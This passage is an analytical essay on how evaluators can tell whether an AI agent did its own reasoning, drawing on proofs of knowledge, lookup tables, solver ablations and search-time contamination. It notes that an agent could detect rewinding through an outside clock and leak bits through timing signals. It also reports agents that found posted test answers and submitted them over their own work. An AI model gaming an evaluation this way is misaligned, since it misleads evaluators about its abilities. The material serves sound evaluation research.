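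This protocol is slow, but Damgård and colleagues give another whose total length is only a constant multiple of ℓ. They also prove that the number of rounds must grow with ℓ if the extractor relies only on rewinding. A prover can defeat rewinding by asking a helper for approval before each answer. The helper counts the rounds and never approves the same one twice, so a rewound prover gets no approval and stops. An AI agent that can read an outside clock or log could detect a rewind in a similar way.

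The verifier is responsible for isolating the prover. For a smart card, Damgård and colleagues suggest metal shielding, or measuring the card's power consumption, since sending a lot of data takes noticeably more energy than the card normally needs. They also warn that a signal can carry more information than its length suggests. If the prover and helper have synchronized clocks, a single pulse sent at one of 1,024 agreed milliseconds conveys ten bits. Isolating an AI agent from a network involves this timing problem as well as difficulties of its own.

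Damgård and colleagues do not limit the prover's contact with others before the first challenge. A prover that received the secret a minute earlier will pass, and should, because it now holds the secret. This is harmless in an identification scheme, but an evaluator still can't tell from a pass whether the agent found the solution itself.

### Secrets that no single machine holds

Even a perfectly isolated prover may consist of several machines. Kelkar and colleagues describe a voter, Alice, who keeps her voting key in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor whose contents even its owner cannot see. The program running there will use the key to vote for Bob but for no one else, so Alice can sell her vote and guarantee delivery. Alice and the device can together pass any ordinary proof of knowledge, although no one can use the key freely. Two people who each hold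 half of a key can also pass by computing the answers jointly.

The standard definition accepts these cases because it treats the prover as one machine and gives the extractor access to all of it. In 2023 and 2024, two groups proposed stronger notions. Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej called theirs *individual* knowledge, and Kelkar and colleagues called theirs *complete* knowledge. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) explains the idea the two share. The prover has to run a huge number of inputs through a hash function, which turns any input into a short, random-looking string. Protected hardware and joint computation are too slow to handle more than a fraction of the inputs, so some machine must process the rest in the open, and those inputs are enough to reveal the secret.

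In one of Kelkar and colleagues' schemes, the prover must solve a puzzle within a time limit using a Bitcoin-mining chip, which accepts only unencrypted input. The scheme draws on an earlier technique in which the prover almost certainly has to hash two answers to the same first message. Anyone watching the input could then extract the secret, as in the small example. The guarantee is weaker than its name suggests because it shows only that *some* party could read the whole secret. If Alice rents the chip from someone else, that person may learn the key without her learning it.

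Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge*, note that some of this work also relies on the doubtful assumption that hashing a long input is a single indivisible step. Real hash functions process a long input piece by piece, so one machine could process the first part and pass an intermediate result to another, and neither would need the whole input. Ciszewski and colleagues demonstrate practical attacks on Kelkar and colleagues' scheme and on an earlier one, and propose repairs. D'Antona and colleagues reduce the number of hashes an honest prover must compute. They make the prover compute the hashes one after another, which slows joint computation so much that far fewer hashes are enough.

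These schemes get their results by adding assumptions about what hardware can do in a given time, not by asking better questions. An evaluator has no comparable assumption about reasoning. If a team of subagents answers every question well, the answers alone will not show whether any member could explain the whole proof.

### Why understanding is harder to test than a secret

The secret in Schnorr's protocol is a fixed number that anyone can check. An extractor could recover the text of the six-people proof from an agent in the same way, but an agent that had only memorized the text would yield it too. An evaluator wants to know whether the agent can *use* the proof, for instance by explaining why the argument needs six people and fails for five. That ability isn't contained in any single string, and there is no formula for combining two good explanations to demonstrate it.

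As a partial substitute, Shieber treats a Turing test as evidence of a general ability. He compares it to throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the region probably covers more than half the board. Likewise, suppose an examinee must be able to answer at least half of all possible questions, and the examiner passes anyone who answers more than three-quarters of a random sample. With k questions, the chance of passing someone who can't answer half is less than e^(−k/16). This upper bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

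The calculation requires independent random draws from a defined set of questions. Nobody can list every question about why a proof works, so the figures do not carry over directly to an understanding test. The same reasoning still applies, because answers to a sample of questions are evidence about the unasked ones only if the examinee could not predict the sample. Shieber also concludes from this that a transcript convinces only the person who chose the questions. A developer who knows which topics a program handles well can produce an impressive conversation by keeping to them. Readers of a published examination therefore need to know how the examiner picked the questions and whether the agent's developers influenced the choice.

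Small amounts of help matter more for reasoning than for secrets. If a problem has 1,024 plausible approaches, only one of which works, an agent that needs an hour to try each would take about 500 hours on average by itself. A helper who knows the answer and has agreed with the agent on a numbered list of the approaches can identify the right one in ten bits, because 2^10 = 1,024. The agent then finishes in an hour. In the six-people problem, ten bits could carry the skill document's advice to start from one person.

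A prover who learns ten bits of a 256-bit secret key still faces 2^246 possibilities, far too many to search. But a ten-bit hint about a proof may leave only routine work. So a ten-bit limit, which is safe in Damgård and colleagues' protocol with 30 rounds, could let a helper convey the central idea of a solution. That protocol also works if it limits only the number of outside messages and not their length. In an understanding test, one such message could contain the whole proof and answers to the likely questions.

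How much a hint matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An agent that turned a ten-bit hint into a complete proof may understand the proof very well, but the helper did most of the searching. To certify that the agent *found* the solution, the evaluator should allow no outside messages during the work, or else report exactly what they contained.

### Help stored in advance

An agent cut off from all contact during a test can still use whatever it brought with it. In the classic example, from Block's paper, a team of programmers writes a table of sensible replies to everything a questioner could type in an hour. A simple machine then looks up each message and prints the stored reply. The machine would hold a sensible conversation on any subject, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of everything clever it says, including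 any puns.

Block contrasts this machine with a two-way radio. Both pass on someone else's intelligence, but the person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the questioner arrived. Shielding the room from radio signals would therefore cut off the radio's replies but not the machine's, which come from a stored table.

One objection is that the table could not exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^1,500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a conceivable counterexample is enough, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible, which would leave room for the table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts the size far higher. Even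 if the judge writes short messages using mostly common words, there are about 10^367 possible messages at each turn, and an hour allows around fifty turns.

Shieber accepts Block's logic but argues that the table's size limits how long the machine could keep talking. He calculates that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits, a deliberately generous figure. The number of possible conversations doubles with each added bit, so a table that size can cover only about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. In reply to Block's suggestion, he also argues that current physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely matter divides. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) shortens the limit by including communication time, and his blog post *in support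 of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts it at no more than a few seconds.

By the same calculation, a language model with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, enough to cover every possible conversation up to about 44 letters, or nine words. A model that can talk sensibly about anything for an hour is therefore not using Block's table.

This is less reassuring for an examination on one proof, because the table only has to cover the questions an examiner is likely to ask. If there are 200 such questions about the six-people problem, and each answer takes 200 words, the table needs 40,000 words of answers, which is shorter than most novels. A model could have memorized that much from textbooks and teaching forums.

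Enlarging the set of questions helps only if no shortcut lets a small table answer them all. Suppose the examiner generates a random pattern of acquaintance among 40 people and asks the agent to name three who all know each other or are all strangers. Forty people form 780 pairs, so there are about 10^235 patterns, too many to store even in a universe of the size Shieber considers. But any six people include a suitable trio, so the agent can ignore the other 34 and use a table of 32,768 entries covering every pattern among those six.

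Block foresaw such devices, and thought that a modest table with a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people. McDermott objects that "one man's tricks are another man's trade." In his view, a program with enough good tricks to pass would be a serious piece of AI and no longer an obvious fake. He also doubts that the full table is obviously mindless. A programmer might produce it by automatically converting a program that models a mind into a list of its responses. If the original program could think, he argues, nobody can simply assume that the converted one does not.

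McDermott's argument gives an evaluator reason to focus on where the table's entries came from rather than on the table itself. The evaluator can't tell this from the answers, because an agent can name the same trio whether it worked out the 32,768 entries itself, learned them from a textbook, or has no table and understands why six people are enough.

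## Solvers, algebra systems and proof assistants

When an agent proves a theorem with the help of a program, how much of the work is the agent's own depends on what the program did. The program can check a finished proof, fill in routine steps, compute a value, or search a space of possibilities and return a verdict. Choosing between the model boundary and the solver boundary matters a great deal when the program searches and much less when it only checks.

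### Four jobs for a program

A tool that only checks work leaves the most for the agent to do. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every proof with its *kernel*, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of the logic. The agent still has to choose the formal statement, find the argument and write it in Lean's language. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, points out that acceptance shows only that a formal statement follows from the stated axioms. People still have to ask whether the statement captures the intended problem, whether the result is new, and how the agent obtained the proof.

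A checker gives the agent more help than that if the agent can consult it repeatedly, using the error messages to repair each attempt. A bare "accepted" or "rejected" carries at most one bit of information, but a message that identifies the failing step can carry many more.

Proof assistants also fill in steps. Sledgehammer, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, selects relevant facts from a library, sends them to outside provers, and tries to rebuild any proof they find in Isabelle. The agent chooses the outline and the intermediate claims, and the program proves the steps between them. Which steps are routine depends on the library. If it contains the theorem, a single command may finish the proof, and the agent has contributed little beyond stating the theorem.

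When an agent uses a computer algebra system to factor a polynomial or evaluate a sum, it still has to decide which quantity is worth computing and what the answer implies. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested whether models work out what the answer implies. Seven models attempted 1,000 competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, with and without a Python interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. Among the correct solutions, though, those written with the interpreter left out more of the steps in the reference solutions (48.8% against 46.2%), and GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred those written without it. In some cases a model had tested many examples and treated the pattern as a proof. Both differences were small, and for two of the seven models the judge preferred the solutions written with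 the interpreter. Still, a correct value is poor evidence that the agent knows why it answers the question.

These tools replace the most of the agent's own work when they search for a solution. A SAT solver receives a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables and either finds an assignment that meets them all or reports that none exists. The agent must still formulate the problem, encode it as conditions, interpret the result, and show that the encoding matches the original question.

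Encoding a problem for a solver can be hard work. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 329 combinatorial problems, some of them larger variants of the six-people problem. Access to Python and general-purpose solvers raised the average score of six leading models by 28 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 18.5% to 70.5%, while Grok 4.20 fell from second place to fifth because others gained more. Cutting the number of tool calls from eight to four lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points, since most successful runs needed several rounds to write and debug an encoding.

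In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old claim about when certain functions can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that the mathematician Andrew Blumberg distinguished a single counterexample from a proof and observed that machines can check far more polynomials than people can. His point is fair if Claude found the counterexample by trying candidates. But knowing where to look can be the main insight in a search, and no one can tell from the counterexample alone whether Claude had that insight.

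### The six people as a SAT problem

To encode the six-people problem, an agent can create one variable for each of the 15 pairs, true if the two people know each other. Six people form 20 trios, and each trio needs two conditions, called *clauses*. For Ana, Ben and Cara, writing AB for "Ana and Ben know each other", these are:

- not AB, or not AC, or not BC (they do not all know each other)
- AB, or AC, or BC (they are not all strangers)

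An assignment that satisfied all 40 clauses would describe six people with no mutual trio of either kind. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", so no such group exists.

This conclusion depends on the encoding. If the agent forgets the second kind of clause, the solver immediately finds a solution in which everyone is a stranger, and the agent can see the mistake. An encoding that demands too much is more dangerous, because it produces the expected verdict for a bad reason. For example, if the agent accidentally drops the last pair from every clause, the shortened clauses require Ana's relationships with any two other people to differ, which is impossible once there are three other people. The solver's report of "unsatisfiable" is then correct for the clauses it was given, but those clauses don't describe the original problem.

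Running the same code on five people exposes the error. If five people sit around a table and each knows only the two neighbors, no three are mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers. A correct encoding, with 10 variables and 20 clauses, is therefore satisfiable, while the faulty one is not. This test catches many mistakes but does not prove that an encoding is faithful. To prove that, the agent must explain that every pattern of acquaintance corresponds to exactly one assignment, and that a clause fails exactly when its three people are all acquaintances or all strangers, whichever that clause forbids.

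The solver can avoid checking all 32,768 patterns, typically by guessing a value and working out what follows. Suppose it has guessed that Ana knows Ben, Cara and Dev. The clauses that include Ana then force Ben, Cara and Dev to be strangers to one another, which violates the clause that forbids exactly that. The short proof uses the same argument. A solver that settles Ana's relationships one at a time needs 20 such branches, because there are 20 ways to arrive at three acquaintances or three strangers. Whoever found the short proof had noticed that all 20 branches are the same, so it needs only one. It relies on the *pigeonhole principle*, by which five people divided into two groups must leave at least three in one group.

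An agent that submits the solver's verdict has reduced the problem to a finite check and, if it ran the five-person test, has taken some care. The short proof, unlike the verdict, shows why six people are enough, and the same argument works in harder cases. Suppose every two people in a group of 17 are friends, acquaintances or strangers. Any one person is related to the 16 others in three ways, so at least six of them must be related to that person in the same way, say as friends. If any two of those six are friends with each other, they form a trio of friends with the first person. If not, the six have only two kinds of relationship among them, and the six-person result applies. An exhaustive check would have to cover about 10^65 patterns of relationships.

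The short proof about Ana is weaker evidence in one respect, because it may have come straight from a textbook in the training data. The solver log contains the 40 clauses that the agent wrote, so an evaluator can see what the agent contributed.

### The dispute over the four-color theorem

Mathematicians and philosophers have argued about proofs of this kind since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring regions differ. They listed more than a thousand arrangements of regions and showed by hand that any smallest counterexample would have to contain one of them. A computer then showed that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them. Much as in the SAT version of the six-people problem, people formulated the problem and the program handled the cases.

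In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could *survey* the computer's part of the proof of the four-color theorem, meaning go through it and see that it is right. He imagined Martians who accept whatever a brilliant mathematician named Simon asserts and write "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Their trust may be well founded, but it rests on Simon's track record and not on an argument. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly by experiment. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) connects this worry with Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people must be able to recognize and reproduce a proof.

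Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko that surveying is how people check that they have a proof, not part of what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected that mathematicians have always relied on long calculations, and that confidence in a calculation rests on experience whether a person or a machine performs it. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, just as they rely on their own memory. On this view, a person can learn the theorem from the computer's output without the justification becoming experimental. Anna-Sara Malmgren has since objected to Burge's general account of testimony, arguing that a listener's justification does depend on experience.

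These philosophers were asking whether someone who relies on a machine *knows* the theorem. An evaluator who wants to know who did the reasoning can agree with Burge that the agent may be fully entitled to accept "unsatisfiable" and still credit the search to the solver. Detlefsen and Luker's point shows that reliability is not a good reason to choose the model boundary, because an agent that writes out all 20 branches in its own text is more likely to make a mistake than the solver. Teller's point suggests that what counts as surveyable depends on the reader, since a model with a long context window could read through a thousand cases, too many for a person to read through.

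It might still learn very little from them. Enayat describes a 1999 argument by Yehuda Rav that mathematicians value proofs for their methods, constructions and connections as well as for the theorems. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any properly stated question. Its users would have the answers without any of those benefits. A SAT solver is something like PYTHIAGORA for finite problems that are not too large. If an evaluator wants to certify that an agent *understands* a result, this seems to me the strongest reason to ask about the proof even when the solver counts as part of the agent.

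*What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A person can inspect any step of the four-color program but there are too many to check them all, whereas nobody can directly read how a neural network came to suggest a lemma. In an AI agent, then, the solver is usually the best understood part, and the network that wrote the encoding needs more of the evaluator's attention.

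### Whether tools extend what a model can solve

AlphaGeometry, an early system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, clearly divided the work between a language model, which proposed extra points and lines to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine, which deduced what followed from them. Moradifam recounts that the system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Its developers, Trieu Trinh and colleagues, also reported ablations, in which they reran the system with a part removed or replaced. The engine solved 14 problems alone and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. Compared with the engine alone, the network's suggestions therefore added 11 of the 25 solutions, and the engine still did the deduction in those.

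Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that tools extend what a model can solve. One of their arguments uses a *random oracle*, an imaginary box that returns a random string of *m* bits for each new question and the same string if the question is repeated. A model with the box can get the string by asking, while a model without it has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^(−*m*). If a model with the box produces a solution that needs the string with probability *p*, the same model without the box produces it with probability *p* × 2^(−*m*). For a 20-bit string, that is about a million times less likely. The mathematics is sound, but the example is closer to looking something up than to reasoning, since a model can't work out a random string by thinking.

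Their other argument concerns length. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and can handle only a limited number. A program that loops over a million cases takes a few dozen tokens to write, but describing each case in words takes millions. So for any token limit, there are problems that a model can solve by writing a program but that are too long to work through in words. Lin and Xu limited responses to 16,384 tokens in their experiments, so a model could not have listed the 32,768 patterns among six people even at one token each.

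The model could, however, have written the short proof. Lin and Xu's theorem compares two ways of carrying out the same method, so it leaves open whether a model without the tool could find a shorter method. The theorem also implies that whether a tool extends a model or only speeds it up depends on the budget. With unlimited text and no mistakes, a model could carry out any ordinary program itself, in text, and the interpreter would only save time. Under a fixed limit, the time saved can determine whether the model solves the problem at all.

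Lin and Xu gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. On 15.4% of the problems, a version trained to use Python succeeded where the original model, working without Python, never did, and on 1.8% only the original succeeded. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the version with Python was ahead by about 9 points. Some of this advantage could come from the extra training rather than from Python, although Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that such training on text alone rarely expands the set of problems a model can solve given many attempts.

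Running the code seems to matter on some tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which two models could still see a working program and its output but could no longer execute anything. Their accuracy on the next step stayed below 0.5%, no matter how often they revised their answers.

Other experiments found much less benefit. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two agents that answer questions about images by writing code. For one agent, 93.2% of the problems it solved with tools could also be solved without them, either by the same agent or by a similar model trained without tools. For the other agent, the figure was 96.0%. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) likewise reports that many apparent gains from tools are on problems a model could already solve in text. The choice of tasks probably explains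 much of the disagreement, since reading a chart rarely requires a long search and many combinatorial problems do. Tools can also save effort. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), models that could run code gave shorter responses than they did in text alone, because a few lines of code replaced long arithmetic. They also scored about 14% higher on average than the models they were trained from, but that gain comes from the whole training method, not only the tool.

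Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue from this kind of overlap that an agent should call an outside tool only when it cannot reliably complete the task by reasoning over what it already has. In their "Theory of Agent", each task requires a minimum total effort, which the agent can divide between internal reasoning and outside tools. They also claim that an agent that habitually delegates tasks it could do internally will not get better at doing them.

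The claim about effort is true largely by definition, because the minimum is defined as the least total that any successful strategy uses, and no way to measure it is given. The claim about improvement is plausible for a model still in training but has little bearing on a single run, because the weights do not change during it. The rule does bring out a distinction that evaluators need, between what an agent *could* have done alone and what it *did*. If an agent can prove the six-people result without tools but calls a solver, it has the ability, but the solver produced that answer.

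### FrontierMath Erdős

The most careful test so far of agents with such tools on unsolved mathematics is *FrontierMath Erdős*, which appeared in September 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures that were still open in August. Bloom selected them from 652 open problems on his website, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model succeeded only if it produced a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation.

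Each model could run commands, edit files and check how much time and money it had left. It had Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, the algebra system SageMath, and several Python packages. It could also launch subagents and consult an offline collection of papers, but had no internet connection. It made one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours, and no human guidance.

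A program called Comparator judged the submissions in an isolated environment. It required the theorem and every definition it depended on to be identical to the benchmark's copy, allowed only Lean's three standard axioms, and replayed the whole proof through the kernel. An agent therefore could not pass by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial, or by switching off the kernel's checks in its own copy of Lean.

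A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 resolved none, nor did two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-6 Astra proved a conjecture about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of numbers, at a cost of $247. For $218, it also disproved a conjecture about coloring infinite networks. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a network might need infinitely many colors however close it was to being colorable with two, but the model showed that three are enough once the network is close enough. It disproved a third conjecture for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the score because the model had exceeded its budget, which happened because the harness calculated its spending using another model's prices.

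They then made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and varied settings. These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main run, and brought the total to five conjectures. GPT-6 Astra resolved the two original conjectures in every repeated attempt, but resolved two of the others in only one of three attempts.

All five models had the same tools, so the tools alone cannot explain why one succeeded where four failed. Luck is also an unlikely explanation because the successes were repeated, though two successes against none would be thin evidence on their own. We cannot tell from the scores how much the tools contributed, because the published runs include none without Lean or SageMath. Lean may have held the models back. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model can find a correct argument and then fail to formalize it, especially if Mathlib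 lacks the standard results it needs. The benchmark also does not establish how new the ideas in a solution are. Its result is best read as an achievement of a model working with solvers, subagents and a library of papers, which is close to the full-system boundary.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

The checks on Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two months later, were even more extensive. The proof consists of 175,187 Lean files. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the checkers confirmed that its main theorem is identical to the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checking programs have themselves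 been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checkers also worked from an inert export of the files so that malicious code in the originals could not interfere.

The theorem is therefore established. These checks would all have given the same result if Alpöge had written all 17 million lines by hand, or if Claude had done everything without him. *Understanding AI* reports that mathematicians are still reading a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct and someone formalizes it, Lean will accept the same theorem from a different source.

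Most public information about the division of labor comes from Alpöge's own note. Hindustan Times explains that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that breaks down when applied to whole numbers. By Alpöge's account, he got around this with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many were needed. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the number Claude suggested was the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026) quotes a passage in which Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right setting, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe."

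This testimony is useful but has obvious limits. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, though he was also giving up credit for a problem he had cared about since childhood. A more serious limit is that he took his account of Claude's part from a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense". The Lean files contain the finished argument but no record of who thought of it, so an evaluator who wanted to certify that Claude found the central argument would need the prompts, drafts and intermediate results from those weeks.

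### Removing each tool and running again

An evaluator who can rerun an agent can remove one program at a time and see what changes, which is better evidence than testimony.

1. Log every call to a program, including its input, output and running time, and note which of the four jobs it did.
2. Remove one tool and run the agent again from the start, with the same limits on text and time and no notes from the earlier run.
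3. If the task makes no sense without the tool, replace it with a weaker one.
4. Repeat each version several times and compare the success rates.

Checking the log comes first because a tool call may contribute nothing to the answer. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an agent was asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, and it wrote code that only displayed the photograph again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a model that used Python to confirm reasoning it had already done. By contrast, if an agent starts by sending 40 clauses to a solver and writes no argument before the result comes back, the solver probably determined the answer.

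The right replacement depends on the job.

| Job | Replacement for the rerun | What success would show |
|---|---|---|
| Check a finished proof | A single "accepted" or "rejected" at the end | The agent can find the proof without error messages |
| Fill in routine steps | Elementary steps only, with no library search | The agent can supply the missing steps |
| Compute a value | A basic calculator | The agent can organize the calculation itself |
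| Search a space | A program that tests one candidate at a time | The agent can narrow the search or avoid it |

Guo and colleagues used two other replacements that need no new tool. They kept the agent's call but blanked out the result, or kept the result and deleted the call. If an agent does equally well with a blank result, the program's output did not help it. Pati and colleagues replayed their logs with the later calls cut off, which shows how many rounds a success required. Their method may underestimate what the agent could do in four rounds, since it might have used them better had it known the limit. An evaluator could also have the solver falsely report that the 40 clauses are satisfiable. An agent that knows the argument about Ana has a reason to distrust that report, unlike one that relied on the solver.

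A single rerun without the tool is not enough, because results can vary between attempts. GPT-6 Astra, for example, resolved some conjectures in only one of three attempts. Even many reruns show only what the agent can do without the tool. The agent may take a different route when the tool is missing, and may do badly only because its training led it to expect the tool. It may also succeed by recalling a memorized proof.

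Suppose an agent solves the six-people problem in all ten runs with a SAT solver and in none without it. The evaluator can certify that the agent formulated the problem, wrote the 40 clauses and tested them on five people. The evaluator should not certify that the model worked out the result alone, because the solver did the search.

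## Search, document stores and saved notes

Unlike a solver, which computes its answer during the run, a search engine returns text that already exists. When an agent uses that text to solve a problem, part of the thinking may be someone else's, and how much depends on what the text contained.

### What retrieval can supply

For the six-people problem, an agent could fetch a background fact, such as the pigeonhole principle, or a method, such as starting from one person and dividing the others into two groups. A page might contain the key lemma (that Ana has at least three acquaintances or at least three strangers among the other five) or the whole proof. The agent could also open notes it saved during an earlier attempt.

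Search, document stores and saved notes each count as outside help under every boundary except the full-system one, unless the evaluator has listed them as allowed. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, listed its offline collection of papers as allowed.

| What the agent fetched | Credit under the model, solver and subagent boundaries | Credit under the full-system boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Background fact | The proof, if the fact was on the allowed list | The proof |
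| Method | Carrying the method out | Finding the method and carrying it out |
| Key lemma | The steps around the lemma | The same steps, plus finding the lemma and seeing that it applies |
| Whole solution | None | Finding it |
| Its own earlier notes | Only the work done since, unless the notes were on the allowed list | The notes too, if the agent worked out what they say |

An evaluator can measure how much each kind of text contributes by supplying it directly. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) gives models the same problem in four settings: alone, with a list of the key concepts, with relevant documents, and with a mix of relevant and irrelevant documents. The first setting tests what a model already knows, and the second tests whether it can combine the right concepts when given them. In the other two, the model must also extract the concepts from the documents. If an agent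 repeatedly fails to prove the six-people result alone but succeeds when given the lemma, it probably could not supply the lemma itself.

### Notes the agent wrote itself

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, apply Clark and Chalmers's conditions for Otto's notebook to an agent's own memory store. They interpret two of the conditions, that Otto always has the notebook and can easily consult it, as a limit on delay. A store inside the agent's own process responds in about 100 microseconds, which is negligible next to a reasoning step of about a second, while a store across a network takes about 110 milliseconds. They conclude that a fast store is eligible to be part of the agent's working memory, but becomes part of it only if the harness makes the agent consult the store and act on what it finds. In their experiments, agents wrote up to 17 notes during a task but read the store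 only once per run, so Khan and Lipizzi do not count that store as extended memory.

When the goal is to assess an agent's own reasoning, the origin of a store's contents matters more than its speed. An evaluator can treat the agent's own notes differently from pages that other people wrote only if the notes are traceable. That requires a log of the run that produced them, the same limits on outside help during that run, and a store that nobody else can write to. Without these, the agent could have copied a note such as "start from one person" from a website a week earlier. Notes written by a different model are that model's work, even if both models ran in the same product.

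Banning notes is rarely practical in long runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes runs of up to 10 million tokens in which the model summarized its earlier context every 50,000 tokens. These summaries are notes from the same run, so an evaluator can reasonably treat them as written reasoning, as long as the text they summarize was allowed.

### When the search finds the test

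Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, gave the first formal account of agents that find the test they are taking. They define *search-time contamination* as a search returning clues about a question's answer that derive from the test set itself. Contamination of training data, by contrast, happens before the run starts. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on three sets of difficult questions. For 1% to 4% of the questions, depending on the set and the agent, the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the posted one and submitted the posted one.

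In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divided the problem into three levels of increasing severity, each with its own detector:

1. *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include an address that points to the test, such as a dataset page or an exam-preparation site. A program compares each address with a list of patterns.
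2. *Question-context leakage*: a page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share, and divides its length by the length of the question.
3. *Explicit answer leakage*: a page contains both the question and the correct answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and flags it only if long verbatim passages of the question appear together with the answer. A similar practice question about a different patient does not count.

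The third detector is fairly reliable. On 160 hand-labeled questions, it caught 83.3% of the leaks with no false alarms, and on a second set about 95% of its flags were correct. The first detector is much cruder because its patterns include common words like "quiz" and "test".

Wang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches and reasoning they could read in full. It answered 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. The last three columns of the table combine the paper's subgroups.

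| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 | 97% | 91% |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 | 98% | 94% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 | 95% | 85% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 | 74% | 40% |
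| HLE-149 | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 | 100% | 23% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 | 89% | 76% |

The paper states that once the agent has found the answer, accuracy exceeds 95% however hard the benchmark is. This is roughly true for four of the benchmarks but not for MedXpertQA or Medbullets.

The agent usually switched to a leaked answer soon after finding it. In one run it found the question on the homework site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and gave the answer printed there. On MedQA, its current answer was right 8% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 90% one step later. The first figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues counted a step as wrong if the agent had no answer yet. Sometimes a website listed the answer options in a different order, and the agent chose the wrong letter before correcting itself a step or two later.

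### How much the leaks raised the scores

Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%. The figure appears to come from HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions whose search results contained no suspicious address. But only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer, so without the leaks the agent's score would have fallen by at most two points.

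The comparison also assumes that the two groups of questions are equally difficult, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose ten problems in a test are famous and easy, and therefore widely copied online. An agent finds the answers to all ten and gets nine right, but gets half of the other problems right. The comparison suggests that the leaks added 40 percentage points on those ten problems, but they added nothing if the agent would have solved nine of them anyway.

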